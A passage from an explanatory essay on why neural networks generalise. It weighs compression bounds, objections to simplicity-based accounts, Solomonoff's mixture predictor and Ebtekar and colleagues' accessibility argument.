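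The bounds explain less about fitting noise than this suggests. Suppose a tenth of the 50,000 CIFAR10 labels are wrong at random, and a network fits them all. Its description must include the errors, which takes about 39,000 bits even if the correct labels need none. The weighted bound is then at least 0.52, and a sharper version for rules with no training errors still gives 0.42. If fitting the wrong labels does no harm, the network is wrong on about 10 per cent of new cases with equally noisy labels. The bound is not vacuous, but it is too loose to show whether fitting the noise did no harm or serious harm. The problem is much smaller for photographs with clean labels.

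### Simple rules and simple classes

The newer accounts say that training picks a simple rule among the many that fit the training data perfectly, where simple may mean small weights, a smooth function or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this leaves an explanatory gap. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the capacity of a class to the generalisation gap, but they know of no comparable theorem for single rules. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes an assumption about the problem look like an application of Occam's razor.

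The weighted bound seems to be such a theorem, since it guarantees a small gap for short rules. But its proof uses only the weights, so the earlier objection to Blumer and colleagues' argument also applies. The bound is equally valid if complicated rules get the short descriptions, and for any rule, somebody could have designed a code that describes it in a single bit. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore regard Wilson's bound as a form of SRM. They accept that compression bounds are non-vacuous, but note that these are tight only if rules that fit the data happen to be short in the code chosen beforehand, which depends on the data.

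Wilson partly addresses the dependence on language. Any program in one programming language can run in another with a compiler, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of the compiler. He puts this at a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of text, but 5 extra kilobytes alone would make the gap term 0.53 on CIFAR10. A language designed to favour strange rules could also need a very long compiler.

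The two sides are also asking for different things. Wilson can show, after training, that a particular network has a short description and therefore a limited gap. Sterkenburg and colleagues want to know why training on photographs produces short networks that also predict well. They discuss three possible answers:

- The world is simple. They find this hard to believe as a general claim, and say that the success of machine learning can't both support it and be explained by it.
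- People collect and organise data in ways that put simple patterns within reach. This may be true of curated image collections, but less so of text gathered from the internet.
- Particular domains have particular structure. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue, for example, that networks succeed on photographs because the statistics of natural images have a specific form that networks can exploit.

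The third answer is the most modest, and the evidence fits it best. Damien Teney and colleagues trace neural networks' preference for simple functions to the ReLU activation function, and find that this preference suits images but not some other kinds of data, such as tables. If they are right, there is no general rule that simpler solutions predict better, and researchers have to find out which preferences suit which kinds of data.

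### Preferring what the learner can reach

Ebtekar and colleagues want a general answer after all, but they replace simplicity with accessibility. They start from a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A predictor gives a probability to each next symbol in a sequence, and its total loss is the sum of ln(1/p) over the symbols that occur. Suppose we have many predictors and give predictor i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Their weighted mixture gives the whole sequence at least wᵢ times the probability that predictor i gives it. So on every sequence

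total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of predictor i + ln(1/wᵢ)

The extra term is the same penalty as in the weighted bound, but here the cases need not be independent or come from one distribution. Solomonoff's mixture contains every computer program and gives a program of b bits a weight of about 2⁻ᵇ. Its total loss exceeds that of a 1,000-bit program by at most about 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per symbol over a million symbols.

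The choice of programming language still affects the weights. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the programs consult everything the learner already has, such as its files, its software and the internet. They call this the learner's information vantage point, and it includes the languages the learner knows. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a few words are enough to specify it to someone who has a copy. Similarly, a method counts as accessible if a short program can find or construct it from the learner's vantage point.

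Their main theorem says that, up to a constant that depends on the reference computer, another predictor can beat this mixture only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner didn't have. A program that contained next year's football results would beat the mixture at predicting them, but nobody can write that program now. They also prove that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers. In their example with arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 18, a learner can easily write a method that settles on f₁(x) = x after the first observation. To single out the cubic f₂ before all three observations, the learner would have to build into the method as much information as the observations contain.

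This improves on appeals to simplicity because it justifies the preference without assuming that the world is simple. The guarantee is relative, though, like ERM's guarantee of coming close to the best rule in its class. If every accessible method predicts badly, the mixture may too, and the theorem ensures only that the learner had no much better option. The learner's information also has to be relevant to the data. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a library that contains every possible book, which is useless because directions to the right one would be as long as the book itself.

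Solomonoff's mixture is also impossible to compute. For any predictor that a computer can run, another that takes about as long makes the opposite predictions and can beat it by an unlimited amount. The theorem doesn't account for computing time, so it can't show that a real network with limited computation does nearly as well as the alternatives.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe their evidence that networks come close to this ideal as preliminary. They cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a wide network with randomly chosen weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks resemble short programs but are not the same thing, and ordinary training does not draw weights at random. They also cite Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs so that they would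 approximate Solomonoff's method. Those networks did well on new sequences. By the no-free-lunch argument, the training data can't be the whole reason, since many functions fit those data and differ everywhere else. Some of the preference among these functions must have come from the networks or the way they were trained.
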